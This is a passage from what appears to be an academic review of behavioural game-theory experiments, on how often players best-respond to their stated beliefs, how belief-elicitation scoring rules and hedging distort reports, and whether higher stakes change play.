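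Students may have picked a colour for some other reason and then reported a belief to justify it, which would make the match look better than it is. Nyarko and Schotter reject one form of this explanation, that students were secretly responding to the average record. If they had been, their choices should have fitted both the stated belief and the average record. Instead, 302 choices fitted the stated belief and neither of the two simple forecasting rules that Nyarko and Schotter examined, while only 67 fitted the average record alone. This doesn't exclude other hidden reasons for choosing a colour.

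Schotter and Trevino (2013) conclude in their survey, *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, that people generally do base their behaviour on the beliefs they report. This is compatible with frequent mismatches, because a person can be guided by a belief without following it every time. A match rate well above chance is enough to show that stated beliefs carry information about choices.

The highest rate, 89%, comes from Manski and Neri (2013), *First- and Second-order Subjective Expectations in Strategic Decision-Making*. They used a hide-and-seek game, in which the seeker wins if both players choose the same place and the hider wins if they choose different ones. If every win pays the same and there are two places, players can find their best response without arithmetic, because the seeker just picks the place where the hider is more likely to be and the hider picks the place where the seeker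 is less likely to look. This may explain why so many choices fit stated beliefs.

### The rates on a common scale

The table below uses the earlier correction for guessing. It covers the studies above, Wolff and Folli's own main experiment, and three more studies from their collection: Danz, Fehr and Kübler (2012), Hyndman and colleagues (2012) and Ivanov (2011).

| Study | Actions per player | Raw rate | Corrected rate |
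|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 28% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, beliefs stated first | 3 | 59% | 39% |
| Danz, Fehr and Kübler | 3 | 63% | 45% |
| Rey-Biel, variable-sum games | 3 | 65% | 48% |
| Hyndman and colleagues | 3 | 66% | 49% |
| Ivanov | 3 | 68% | 52% |
| Rey-Biel, constant-sum games | 3 | 69% | 54% |
| Hyndman and colleagues | 4 | 56% | 41% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 58% |
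| Ivanov | 2 | 57% | 14% |
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| Manski and Neri | 2 | 89% | 78% |

The correction changes the ranking. The raw rate is higher in Nyarko and Schotter's study than in Rey-Biel's constant-sum games, but the corrected rate is slightly lower. Ivanov's two-action games rank above Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's games on the raw rate but last in the table on the corrected rate.

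Apart from the two extremes, both in two-action games, the corrected rates lie between 28% and 58%. In a four-action game such as the 2-Step game, that range would correspond to raw rates between 46% and 69%. Higher stakes could therefore improve the match a lot, unless the failures have a cause that money can't change.

Participants sometimes choose against their stated beliefs even when finding the best response takes no difficult arithmetic. In Wolff and Folli's experiment, participants chose one of four boxes and won €7 if a randomly drawn earlier participant had chosen a different one. The best response was therefore the box with the lowest stated probability. When there was only one such box, participants chose another one 32% of the time.

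### What a mismatch costs

The graded measure introduced earlier shows how much players lose by departing from their beliefs, which a best-response rate does not. It gives the expected payoff of a choice as a share of the highest attainable expected payoff, after rescaling payoffs to run from 0 to 1.

Without the rescaling, money that doesn't depend on the choice would distort this share. Under the belief described earlier, for example, a2 is 5 points worse than a1 in the 2-Step game. If the guaranteed $2.00 counts as part of the payoff, a2 earns 98.9% of the best attainable amount with $0.50 at stake and 92.2% with $20 at stake. The same mistake looks worse at the higher stake only because the $2.00 is a smaller part of the payoff.

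Rey-Biel's earlier version uses another measure that is unaffected by constants and scaling. It divides the expected loss from a choice by the largest expected loss possible under the same belief. In the 2-Step example, choosing a2 loses 5 of a possible 32 points, or 16%, while a3 loses 59% and a4 loses 100%. One drawback is that a single very bad action makes the other mistakes look small. Without a4, choosing a2 would lose 26% of the maximum.

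Rey-Biel's students gave up an average of about £0.30 per game in one role and £0.32 in the other, or 11% and 16% of the largest possible losses. These averages include the 73% of choices that lost nothing, so the average mismatch cost around £1.17 if the game counted for payment. Only one game in ten counted, so the expected loss from a mismatch was about 12 pence.

These losses are smaller than random clicking would produce. Always choosing the middle-ranked action would have lost 40% of the maximum in one role and 55% in the other, so choosing at random among the three actions would have lost roughly 47% and 52%. If random clicks had caused all the mismatches, they would have made up about 40% of choices, and average losses would have been around 19% and 20%. The actual losses of 11% and 16% suggest that students mostly avoided the mistakes that would have lost the most, as the logit rule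 predicts.

Wolff and Folli found a similar pattern when they measured the gap in stated probability between the best box and the second-best, which is also the gap in the chance of winning. When this gap was ten percentage points wider, the best-response rate was about six points higher. This estimate is imprecise, but in a later experiment with €6 prizes the difference was about 12 points and statistically clear.

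In the logit rule, widening the gap in expected payoff between two actions has the same effect on the choice between them as raising the stakes. But the gaps were not randomly assigned, so a closer match between beliefs and choices at wider gaps doesn't establish that stakes matter. Participants who state sharper beliefs may also be more attentive or more confident in those beliefs, and either could improve the match without any influence from money.

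Counting mistakes and measuring how much they reduce earnings give even more different results in a repeated game. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* uses data from 394 students who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, defecting pays a player more whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After each round, there was a 75% chance of another. Each student picked one of ten strategies for the whole game, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move, and stated how common they thought each strategy was.

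In the first game, only about a quarter of the students chose an exact best response. Correcting for guessing among ten strategies lowers this to 17%, close to the bottom of the table above. But about half of the students secured at least 95% of the highest possible expected payoff. A student can easily miss the exact best response and lose almost nothing, because many of the strategies differ only in how they react to a defection. Against an opponent who never defects first, these strategies lead to identical play and earnings.

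Raising the stakes could therefore improve choices in ways that the best-response rate does not capture, for example by shifting players from a terrible action to the second-best one. It could also raise the rate substantially while increasing players' expected payoffs very little, if most of the mistakes it removes are choices that were almost as good as the best response.

### Why comparing studies cannot show the effect of stakes

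Because these experiments paid different amounts, comparing them might show how stakes affect the fit between choices and stated beliefs. In the table below, the money at stake is the difference between the highest and lowest amounts a player could earn from one choice. The last two columns adjust both for the chance that the choice counted for payment and for guessing.

| Study | At stake if the choice counted | Choices that counted | Average at stake per choice | Corrected rate |
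|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rey-Biel, earlier version | up to £10 | 1 in 10 | up to £1.00 | 60% |
| Wolff and Folli | €7 | 1 in 24 | €0.29 | 58% |
| Nyarko and Schotter | $0.15 | all | $0.15 | 50% |

A pound was worth about $1.85 at the time of Rey-Biel's experiment, so the average amount at stake per choice was up to 12 times what Nyarko and Schotter offered. The corrected rate is ten points higher, but this is hard to interpret as a modest effect of stakes, partly because the size of the difference in pay is unclear. For someone who treats each choice as if it were the one that counts, the stake is £10, more than 120 times the amount in Nyarko and Schotter's game.

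The studies also differ in many other ways. Nyarko and Schotter's students met the same opponent 60 times and could learn from experience, while Rey-Biel's participants got no feedback until the end. Wolff and Folli's participants did not face live opponents, and they usually saw a sample of earlier participants' choices before making their own.

Practice can raise the best-response rate even without feedback. In Wolff and Folli's main experiment, the rate rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each task, or nearly 20 points over the 24 tasks. An experiment with few rounds could therefore show a much lower rate than a longer one with the same incentives.

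Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found that asking people about their beliefs can change how they play a repeated game. Nyarko and Schotter found no such effect in theirs.

The game itself may be the largest problem. In Rey-Biel's earlier version, the best-response rate ranged from about 71% to 84% in the eight dominance-solvable games but was only about 50% in the two games without dominated actions. The same students played all ten games for the same money, yet the rate varied by some 30 percentage points, nearly twice the gap between the lowest (52%) and highest (69%) raw rates for three-action games in the table of studies.

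Differences this large could easily hide a real effect of stakes, and the choice of games alone could produce an apparent one. Statistical adjustment can't separate the effect of stakes from the effects of game and procedure when each study has its own game, procedure and level of pay. To isolate the effect of money, an experimenter has to randomly assign people to different stakes and keep the game, instructions and belief questions the same.

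## How belief reports are paid for, and what larger payments do to them

A best-response rate depends on both the reported belief and the choice. If higher stakes change the beliefs players report, the rate can rise or fall even if nobody chooses differently.

Suppose a player of the 2-Step game holds the earlier belief of 30%, 35%, 20% and 15% and correctly chooses a1, but reports 27%, 29%, 23% and 21%, moving every number closer to 25%. Action a2 is the best response to that report by one point, so the correct choice counts as a mismatch. The same report could also hide an error, because a player who wrongly chose a2 would look consistent.

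Players may have a financial reason to shade their reports, depending on how the experimenter pays for them.

### The quadratic scoring rule

Experimenters often pay for accurate reports so that participants take the question seriously. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which people who want the highest average payment do best by reporting exactly what they believe. The best-known one is the *quadratic scoring rule*. Someone who gives an event a probability of q receives

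1 − (1 − q)² dollars if the event happens, and 1 − q² dollars if it does not.

If the person's true belief is p, the average payment is 1 − p + 2pq − q². This is highest at q = p, and any other report lowers it by (q − p)² dollars. For someone who believes an event has an 80% chance, three possible reports compare as follows.

| Report | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Average payment |
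|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96 cents | 36 cents | 84 cents |
| 70% | 91 cents | 51 cents | 83 cents |
| 50% | 75 cents | 75 cents | 75 cents |

Reporting 70% costs one cent on average but narrows the difference between the good and bad outcomes from 60 cents to 40. A risk-averse person may accept that loss and report a probability closer to 50% than the one they believe.

How far they go depends on their utility function u. Writing u′ for the value of a little extra money, the best report satisfies

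p × (1 − q) × u′(payment if the event happens) = (1 − p) × q × u′(payment if it does not).

If u(x) is the square root of x, a person with an 80% belief reports 73.7%. Multiplying both payments by ten, or any other factor, doesn't change this report as long as the person ignores their other wealth, because both u′ terms change by the same factor. Square-root utility has constant *relative risk aversion*: a person's dislike of gambling a given percentage of their money doesn't depend on how much money they have.

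Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove that under the quadratic rule and other common scoring rules, larger payments move a risk-averse person's reports further towards the middle if relative risk aversion rises with the payment, and closer to the truth if it falls. One of their examples uses the utility function u(x) = −(2 − x)², for payments of up to $2. Relative risk aversion is then x/(2 − x), which rises from one third at 50 cents to one at a dollar. Solving the condition above for this function gives the following reports.

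| True belief | Report when the rule pays up to $1 | Report when it pays up to $2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.2% | 53.4% |
| 80% | 73.5% | 61.4% |
| 90% | 84.3% | 67.5% |

Doubling the payment makes an 80% belief look like a 61% one.

Other wealth can have a similar effect. Suppose the person with square-root utility also takes $100 of savings into account. With an 80% belief, they report almost exactly 80% when the rule pays up to $1, but 77.2% when it pays up to $100. Many experimenters keep payments for reports small for this reason. But Armantier and Treich point out that small payments distort reports more for anyone whose relative risk aversion falls as payments rise.

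### Tenfold payments in Burkina Faso

Armantier and Treich tested the effect of larger payments with 134 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, in three groups. Participants faced 30 events that depended on the roll of two ten-sided dice, with true chances from 3% to 90%. For each event they picked one of 149 pairs of payments, which amounted to reporting a probability under the quadratic rule. One group could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. A second group could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a graduate's typical monthly starting salary. A third group saw the larger amounts but received a flat fee whatever its members chose.

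For the simplest events, when the true chance rose by ten points from around 50%, average reports rose by about seven points at the ordinary payment and only three at the tenfold payment. Reports below 7% or above 93% fell from about one per person to about one for every forty people. The larger payment made reports much less accurate, as expected if relative risk aversion rises with the payment.

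Reports from the flat-fee group were less biased, rising nine points for every ten-point increase in an event's actual probability, but they were also noisier. These participants more often assigned a lower probability to the more likely of two events. Random errors can also make choices that are consistent with beliefs look like mismatches, so paying a flat fee has a drawback too.

A distortion of this size could change whether a choice in the 2-Step game counts as a best response to the reported belief. Suppose reports about four actions shrink towards 25% in the same proportions that Armantier and Treich found for simple events around 50%. A player who believes the probabilities are 30%, 35%, 20% and 15% would report about 29%, 32%, 21% and 18% at the ordinary payment, and a1 would still be the best response. At ten times that payment, the player would report about 26%, 28%, 24% and 22%,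 and the best response would be a2. An experimenter who multiplied the payments for both choices and reports by ten might conclude that higher stakes had made this player less consistent.

Harder questions also led to more shading. When events depended on the sum of the two dice, average reports at the ordinary payment rose by only about five points for every ten-point rise in the true probability. Predicting an opponent is harder still, since nobody can calculate the right answer. But when a question is hard, reports near the middle may be honest, because someone who can't work out a probability may actually hold a less extreme belief.

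### Paying in chances instead of money

The *binarised scoring rule* uses the same device for reports as the 2-Step experiment used for choices. Accuracy raises the chance of winning a fixed prize, not the amount of money. The chance is

1 − ½ × [the sum of (report − outcome)² over all the opponent's actions],

where the outcome is 1 for the action the opponent actually takes and 0 for the others. With only two possible outcomes, this becomes the quadratic rule above with chances in place of dollars.

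Suppose a player of the 2-Step game reports probabilities of 30%, 35%, 20% and 15% for the opponent's four actions. If the opponent plays a2, the squared errors sum to 0.09 + 0.4225 + 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.575, and the player has a 71.25% chance of the prize. If the opponent plays a4, the chance is 51.25%. If the report matches the player's belief, the average chance under that belief is 63.75%, and no other report gives a higher average.

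As with choices, paying people in chances to win a prize makes risk aversion irrelevant in theory, so anyone who prefers winning does best by reporting honestly. The best report is the same whether the prize is $1 or $100, which makes the rule attractive for studying stakes.

Honest reporting improves a player's chance of the prize very little. A player who reports 25% for every action has a 62.5% chance whatever the opponent does, only 1.25 percentage points below the average from honest reporting. With a $20 prize, the difference is worth 25 cents on average. A player who finds it hard to average the four chances, or who prefers a fixed 62.5% chance, therefore loses little by giving a false report.

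Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule in a task where the researchers knew the honest answer. Undergraduates were told the probability that a random draw would pick a red urn rather than a blue one, such as eight in ten, and were then asked to report that probability for a chance to win $8. All participants were told that accurate reporting gave them the best chance of winning. Some also saw exactly how likely each report was to win the prize if the draw picked the red urn and if it picked the blue one.

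Participants who saw these numbers gave false reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. When the true chance was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. Among participants who saw the numbers, false reports tended to fall between the truth and 50%. One of these participants explained that a report of 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the draw had picked.

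Danz and colleagues ran further versions to find the cause:

- A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false reports away from 50% only to 39.8%. Difficulty with arithmetic therefore explains part of the problem at most.
- Some participants started without the numbers but learned their chance of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.
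- Other participants chose directly among pairs of winning chances, without any question about beliefs. Most failed to pick the pair with the highest overall chance, and they leaned towards pairs whose two chances were similar.

People's attitudes to risk did not predict who gave false reports, so the distortion is more likely to come from how people think about the two chances than from risk attitudes, whose effect the binarised rule removes. The quadratic rule did badly in the same test, where showing participants the numbers raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2% when the true chance was not 50%.

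The prize was $8 throughout, so the experiment does not show whether a bigger prize strengthens or weakens the pull towards the middle. It does suggest that explaining the payment in words, without numerical examples, may reduce false reports. Participants given this explanation reported falsely only 24.5% of the time.

### Using the report as insurance

Experimenters usually ask about an event that affects the participant's own earnings. Someone who has chosen a1 in the 2-Step game does badly if the opponent plays a4. If the experimenter pays money for both tasks, a cautious player can insure against this by exaggerating the probability of a4, which raises the payment for the report if a4 is played. With the belief above, moving seven percentage points of probability from a1 to a4 is enough to make a2 the best response to the reported belief.

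Armantier and Treich studied such side interests by paying further groups of students in Ouagadougou a bonus if the event happened. As predicted, these students gave lower probabilities, especially for likely events, though the effect was smaller than the theory implied. Others could bet on the events, and they combined large bets on likely events with cautious reports. Armantier and Treich suggest that such insurance, called *hedging*, may explain some failures to best respond to stated beliefs. They also note that most laboratory experiments pay less than theirs, which may give people less reason to hedge.

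Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, give the example of a game in which two players each choose A or B and win $10 if they choose the same letter. Each can also win $10 by guessing the other's choice. Choosing A and guessing B pays exactly $10 whatever the other player does, while choosing A and guessing A pays $20 if the other player chooses A and nothing otherwise. A player with square-root utility prefers the certain $10 unless they are at least 71% sure that the other will choose A.

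The remedy is to pay for only one of the two tasks, picked at random after both are complete. Choosing A and guessing B then gives a 50% chance of $10. If the other player chooses A with probability 60%, choosing and guessing A gives a 60% chance of $10. Income from one task can no longer make up for a loss in the other, so the insurance has no value. Paying for one task also halves the average amount at stake in each, but experimenters can offset this by doubling the payments.

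Blanco and colleagues compared paying for both tasks with paying for one. They found no sign of hedging in a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. Similar numbers of first movers took the risk of cooperating under the two methods (16 and 17 out of 30), and those who did made nearly identical predictions about others. However, the opportunity to hedge was small and hard to spot.

In a second game, the chance to hedge was obvious. Students earned 16 or 14 units if they and their partner picked different letters, and up to 15 units for predicting the partner's letter. Choosing X and confidently predicting X guaranteed at least 15 units. When both tasks paid, 32.5% of students picked a combination of this kind, compared with 16.2% when only one task paid. Some students who didn't hedge changed their play because they expected their partners to hedge, so paying for both tasks can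 affect even people who don't want to hedge themselves.

Some students still made choices that looked like hedging when they were paid for only one task. Some of them were guessing, and a few explained that they wanted to be sure of getting one task right, which gave them a known 50% chance of being paid instead of a chance that depended on their partner.

### Whether asking for beliefs changes play

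Even an honest report of beliefs can mislead if being asked for it changes the player's choice. Rutström and Wilcox studied this by having pairs play 36 rounds of a game with very lopsided payoffs. One player chose up or down and the other chose left or right. Up and left paid the first player $3.80, down and right paid 20 cents, and the other two combinations paid nothing. The second player earned 20 cents whenever the first earned nothing. Some answered no questions about beliefs, others made an unpaid guess before each choice, and the rest reported a probability and could earn up to ten cents under a quadratic rule.

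Reporting probabilities changed the first player's choices but not the second player's. Rutström and Wilcox suspect that the $3.80 attracts people to playing up before they have thought much about the opponent, and that a question about beliefs prompts them to do so. If so, the effect should be weaker when no action stands out. That prediction fits the results of Nyarko and Schotter, who found no effect in their game of Green and Red, where matching on either colour paid similar amounts. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker also found mostly insignificant effects in their one-shot games. However, Blanco and colleagues cite an experiment by Rachel Croson in which unpaid questions about beliefs made people more likely to play the dominant action in a prisoner's dilemma.

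In a study of stakes, asking players for their beliefs could hide part of the effect of money. If the question already prompts players with $0.50 at stake to think about their opponent, a $20 prize has less room to increase that thinking.

Some belief questions give players a direct financial reason to choose differently, and Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, work out when an experimenter can avoid this. In their theory, experimenters can safely ask for a player's whole belief about the opponent if they use a standard scoring rule and pay at random for either the choice or the report. The problem is harder to avoid when they ask players how likely their own choice is to turn out best.

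The 2-Step game shows why. Suppose a player has a uniform belief, and a binarised rule with the same prize pays for the answer to this second question. If the choice counts, a2 gives a 55% chance of the prize and a3 gives 40%. If the answer counts, a player who chose a2 has an 81.25% chance with the honest answer, which is 25% because a2 is the best action only against a4. A player who chose a3 can answer 0% and be certain of the prize, because a3 is never the best action. With each task equally likely to count, the overall chance is 68.1% for a2 and 70% for a3, so paying for the answer makes a3 worth choosing even though it is dominated.

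Pęski and Stewart show that experimenters can avoid this by asking how much the player expects to earn from the choice. Experimenters can then truthfully tell participants to treat the tasks separately. In experiments by Danz and colleagues, this kind of plain assurance worked better than numerical detail.

### Raising the prize for choices without disturbing the reports

Comparisons of low and high stakes need the same scoring rule at both, because rules that all reward accuracy can make different answers optimal. *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation* (Canen and Chakraborty, 2022) shows that a bonus for guesses within a narrow margin leads people to report roughly the value they think most likely, while a penalty based on squared error leads them to report the average of the values they consider possible. In one of the paper's examples, the most likely value is 14% and the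 average is 27%. Suppose these were a player's reports about a4 in the 2-Step game, with 35% on a2 in both cases. The best response would be a1 if the report were 14% and a2 if it were 27%. The average is the right one to use because it determines expected payoffs.

The order of the tasks should also be the same at every payment level. If players with $20 at stake reported their beliefs first and players with $0.50 at stake chose first, any difference between the groups could come from the $20 group having thought about the opponent before choosing.

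It is harder to decide whether the prize for the report should rise with the prize for the choice. If both rise, players may think more carefully about their reports, and the match could improve just because the reports are more accurate. Players may also distort their reports more. If only the prize for the choice rises, the payment for reports cannot explain any change in them, but players who could win $20 for the choice may give little thought to a report worth a few cents. Paying for one randomly selected task prevents hedging in either design but does not solve this problem. An experimenter could separate the effects of the two prizes with four groups, combining a low or high prize for the choice with a low or high prize for the report.

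## Experiments that raise stakes and record choices alone

Most experiments that vary the stakes of a game never ask players what they expect their opponents to do. This avoids the distortions that come with belief reports, but the results can't show directly whether choices fit beliefs.

Take a game with two actions, Up and Down. 60% of players choose Up, and Up is the best response to the beliefs of 60% of players. If these are the same people, every choice fits the belief behind it. But the two groups may have as little as 20% of all players in common, in which case the other 80% choose against their beliefs. In general, if a share f of players choose Up and a share g hold beliefs that favour Up, the best-response rate lies between

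|f + g − 1| and 1 − |f − g|.

An experiment that records only choices measures f, the share of players who choose Up, but not g, the share whose stated beliefs make Up the best response. Without g, the best-response rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. Higher stakes could therefore raise the rate from 20% to 100% without changing f. If players always best-respond and higher stakes change their beliefs, f and g move together while the rate stays at 100%.

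Choosing a dominated action reveals a mismatch even when beliefs are not recorded, because the action is not a best response to any belief. In most of the experiments below, every action is a best response to some belief, so choices alone cannot reveal a mismatch.

### Quadrupling the payoffs

*The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior* (McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey, 1999) tested whether play changes with payoff size as logit quantal response equilibrium predicts. In three of the games, one player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right. The first player earns something only from Up and Left or Down and Right, and the second player only from the other two combinations.

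| Game | First player, Up and Left | First player, Down and Right | Second player, Up and Right or Down and Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 36 | 4 | 4 |

Every payoff in game C is four times the corresponding payoff in game A. Game B has the first player's payoffs from A and the second player's from C.

The first player does better with Up if the chance of Left is above 10%, and the second player does better with Right if Up is more likely than Down. In the only Nash equilibrium of each of the three games, the first player chooses Up half the time and the second chooses Left 10% of the time.

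Logit quantal response equilibrium predicts that play will differ between the games. The table below gives its predictions with λ set to 5.38 per unit of payoff in every game, the value McKelvey and colleagues estimated for game A.

| Game | Predicted share choosing Up | Predicted share choosing Left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 69.0% | 11.5% |
| B | 55.0% | 10.4% |
| C | 55.1% | 10.1% |

The first player's behaviour changes most between A and B, even though only the second player's payoffs differ. With more at stake, the second player reduces Left more sharply when the first player chooses Up more often than Down. Once the first player chooses Up slightly more than half the time, Left becomes too rare to make Up attractive.

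From game B to game C, the first player's own payoffs quadruple, but the predicted share choosing Up hardly changes. A researcher who compared the first player's choices in these two games would find almost no difference, even if the theory were exactly right and λ stayed the same.

Each session had 12 people and 50 rounds per game. McKelvey and colleagues tested four predictions about how payoff size affects play, and none of the predicted changes was statistically significant. Each session produced 600 choices per game, but because these came from only 12 people who reacted to one another, they contain much less independent evidence than 600 choices by separate people.

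The estimates of λ give a similar result. If players valued each unit of payoff equally at both scales, as the standard logit rule assumes, λ would be the same in games A and C. If they cared only about the ratios between payoffs, λ would fall to a quarter of its value, or about 1.35. McKelvey and colleagues estimated 5.38 in game A and 1.97 in game C, so payoffs four times as large had only about one and a half times the influence on choices (4 × 1.97 against 5.38). The model also fitted the data significantly better when λ could differ from person to person.

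These estimates may understate how much larger payoffs help people act on their beliefs, because the equilibrium model behind them assumes that beliefs are correct. In such a model, someone who always best-responds to a mistaken belief looks insensitive to money. If beliefs remained inaccurate in game C, the estimated λ could be low even if every choice was a best response to the player's belief.

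Best-response rates would be hard to interpret in these games even with data on beliefs. If players' beliefs match the predicted frequencies above, Up is the first player's best response in every game, because the predicted frequency of Left is always slightly above 10%. The predicted best-response rate therefore falls as the stakes rise, from 69% in game A to 55% in game C. The opponent's more careful play reduces the payoff gap between Up and Down from 0.15 units to 0.04, so the first player has little reason to prefer either. A dominance-solvable game such as the 2-Step game avoids this problem, because one action is clearly best when opponents make fewer mistakes.

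### Twelve games for £5 or £25

In *Incentive Magnitude Effects in Experimental Games*, Pulford, Colman and Loomes (2018) covered a wider range of games. They recruited 94 students and employees at the University of Leicester and randomly assigned half of them to payoffs five times as large as the other half's. Everyone played eight games with three actions and four games with four actions, once each and without feedback. No game had an action that was best whatever the opponent did.

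The experimenters paid participants for one randomly chosen game, which was worth up to £5 in one group and up to £25 in the other. Participants earned an average of £3.44 from their choices in the first group and £17.45 in the second. Each game had a one in twelve chance of being chosen, so the average amount at stake per choice was at most 42 pence in the first group and £2.08 in the second.

Choices did not differ significantly between the groups in any of the twelve games. But with 47 people in each group, only a large difference would have been easy to detect. For an action that about half of people choose, the smallest difference that a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

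2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n),

where n is the number of people in each group. With n = 47, this comes to 29 percentage points. If higher stakes had raised the share choosing some action from 40% to 55%, a single game would probably have missed it.

Pooling the games gives a more sensitive test, and the simplest way to pool them is to add up the twelve chi-square statistics, which measure how far the two groups' choices differ in each game. If stakes had no effect, the sum would average about 26. The actual sum is 15.5, so there is no sign of many small differences that were not significant individually.

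This test cannot show whether people shifted towards a particular way of reasoning, because the label A marks a different kind of choice in each game. But Pulford and colleagues include a table of the actions that several theories predict, which makes it possible to count the choices that fit each theory across games. One of these theories is *team reasoning*, in which players ask what would be best for the pair and do their part.

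| Type of choice | Payoffs up to £5 | Payoffs up to £25 |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 action, all 12 games | 261 of 564 (46.3%) | 244 of 564 (43.3%) |
| Level-2 action, the 8 games where it differs from level 1 | 37 of 376 (9.8%) | 36 of 376 (9.6%) |
| Team-reasoning action, all 12 games | 173 of 564 (30.7%) | 170 of 564 (30.1%) |

With 564 choices per group, the detectable difference would shrink to about 8 points if the choices were independent. But people who take the level-1 action in one game may be more likely to take it in the next. If the correlation between any two choices by the same person is 0.1, the detectable difference is about 12 points. With that correlation, the 95% confidence interval for the change in level-1 choices runs from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 5.

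The pooled data therefore make it unlikely that a fivefold increase in pay greatly changed how people reasoned in these games. They are weaker evidence on whether choices fitted beliefs, because the level-1 action fits a uniform belief and many participants may have believed something else. When asked afterwards about their reasons, participants gave average ratings of 4.85 and 4.66 out of 7 to predicting the other person's likely choice and responding to it, and 3.94 and 4.49 to assuming that all the other person's actions were equally likely.

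Only one of the ten reasons differed significantly between the groups. People with larger payoffs were less likely to say that they had aimed for the highest number in the grid, with an average rating of 2.74 compared with 3.91. Someone who does this ignores the opponent, so higher stakes could have encouraged people to think about what the opponent would do. Pulford and colleagues suggest instead that the highest number stood out less when all the payoffs were attractive. If there were no real differences, ten independent tests would still produce a result this strong about 4% of the time.

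Some participants may also have had goals other than their own earnings. Maximising the total payoff to both players received average ratings of 5.53 and 5.89, among the highest for any reason. Multiplying both players' payoffs by five would not remove a mismatch caused by this motive.

### When higher stakes do change choices

Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games* that larger payoffs changed behaviour in one type of game. Two students each chose a piece of paper marked A or B and earned money only if they chose the same letter. A is the more obvious choice because it comes first in the alphabet. Each student played a single game once, so all they could earn beyond fixed payments depended on one decision.

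When both players earned the same amount for matching, 41 of 48 students chose A for £0.50, 40 of 48 for £5 and 47 of 48 for £15. Raising the amount tenfold from £0.50 to £5 made no significant difference, but tripling it to £15 did.

The best response in this game is whichever letter the player thinks the other person is more likely to choose. If everyone expected A at every stake, the best-response rate rose from 85% at £0.50 to 98% at £15. If the few students who chose B did so because they expected B, the rate was 100% throughout and the larger payoff changed only students' beliefs. Parravano and Poulsen hypothesized that high stakes make players think harder about how to coordinate and so notice that the labels can help, which would change both what players expect and what they choose.

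In a second version of the game, the players preferred different letters. At the middle stake, matching on A paid one player £5 and the other £6, and matching on B reversed these amounts. At every stake, between 42% and 54% of students in each role chose A, and the stakes had no significant effect. A player in this game should choose the letter that pays them less only if they think the other player is at least 55% likely to choose it. Because about half chose each letter, the bounds above allow a best-response rate anywhere from near zero to near 100%. It could be near 100% if beliefs were divided in the same way as choices, or near zero if most players misjudged which letter suited their own belief.

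Both players' stakes rose together in this experiment and in that of Pulford and colleagues. A student playing for £15 might choose A without thinking any harder, because the other person also has £15 at stake and seems more likely to take the game seriously. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves make this criticism of earlier experiments in general.

The same difficulty arises in centipede games, the type Wang studied, in which players choose between ending the game and passing. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves cite experiments in which higher stakes sometimes moved play towards the equilibrium, which is to end the game immediately. A player who expects the opponent to end the game at the next turn does better by ending it now. Players could therefore end the game earlier because they act more carefully on their beliefs, or because they have become more pessimistic about how long the opponent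 will keep passing.

### Rewarding the best response in stag hunts

In 2001, Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck varied how much players gained by choosing the best response. They used three versions of the *stag hunt*, a game in which two players do best if both choose X, but a player who chooses X alone gets nothing. The other action, Y, always pays something.

| Version | X against X | X against Y | Y against X | Y against Y |
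|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest reward for best-responding | 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 |
| Middle reward | 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Largest reward | 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 |

In every version, X is the best response if the player thinks the opponent has more than an 80% chance of choosing X, and Y is the best response below that. If q is this chance, X pays more than Y by

15 × (q − 0.8), 25 × (q − 0.8) or 50 × (q − 0.8)

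units in the three versions. A player who thinks the chance is 60% and wrongly chooses X therefore gives up 3, 5 or 10 units. Players met repeatedly and could see how earlier rounds had gone. When the reward for best-responding was larger, their choices were more sensitive to this history.

But the three versions differ in risk as well as scale. The payoffs from X always range from 0 to 45, while those from Y range over 30 units in the first version, 20 in the second and only 5 in the third. Y therefore becomes safer as the reward for best-responding grows. A cautious player might choose Y more often for that reason, with no change in how well they act on what they expect.

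In *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, Dubois, Willinger and Nguyen-Van separate these two changes by comparing three stag hunts in which the reward for best-responding and the *riskiness ratio* do not always change together. The riskiness ratio is the range of payoffs from one action relative to the range from the other.

Their comparison at a constant riskiness ratio comes close to a pure change in stakes. If the switching point also stays the same, for example at 80%, every payoff gap changes by the same multiple. The constant ratio then requires the ranges of both actions to change by that multiple too, as long as each action still pays more against the same choice by the opponent. Both conditions hold only if all four payoffs are multiplied by one number, with or without the same constant added to each.

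When Dubois and colleagues made Y relatively safer without changing the reward for best-responding, players chose it much more often. When they increased the reward while holding the riskiness ratio constant, players best-responded more and reacted more strongly to the history of play, but the overall frequencies of the two actions did not change. This improvement would not have been visible from data on how often people chose X and Y alone.

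An example shows how both results can hold at once. One group of players has recently seen opponents choose X 90% of the time, and an equally large second group has seen them choose it 60% of the time. If everyone expects opponents to keep choosing X at the rate they have seen, X is the best response in the first group and Y in the second.

| Reward for best-responding | X in first group | X in second group | X overall | Best-response rate |
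|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
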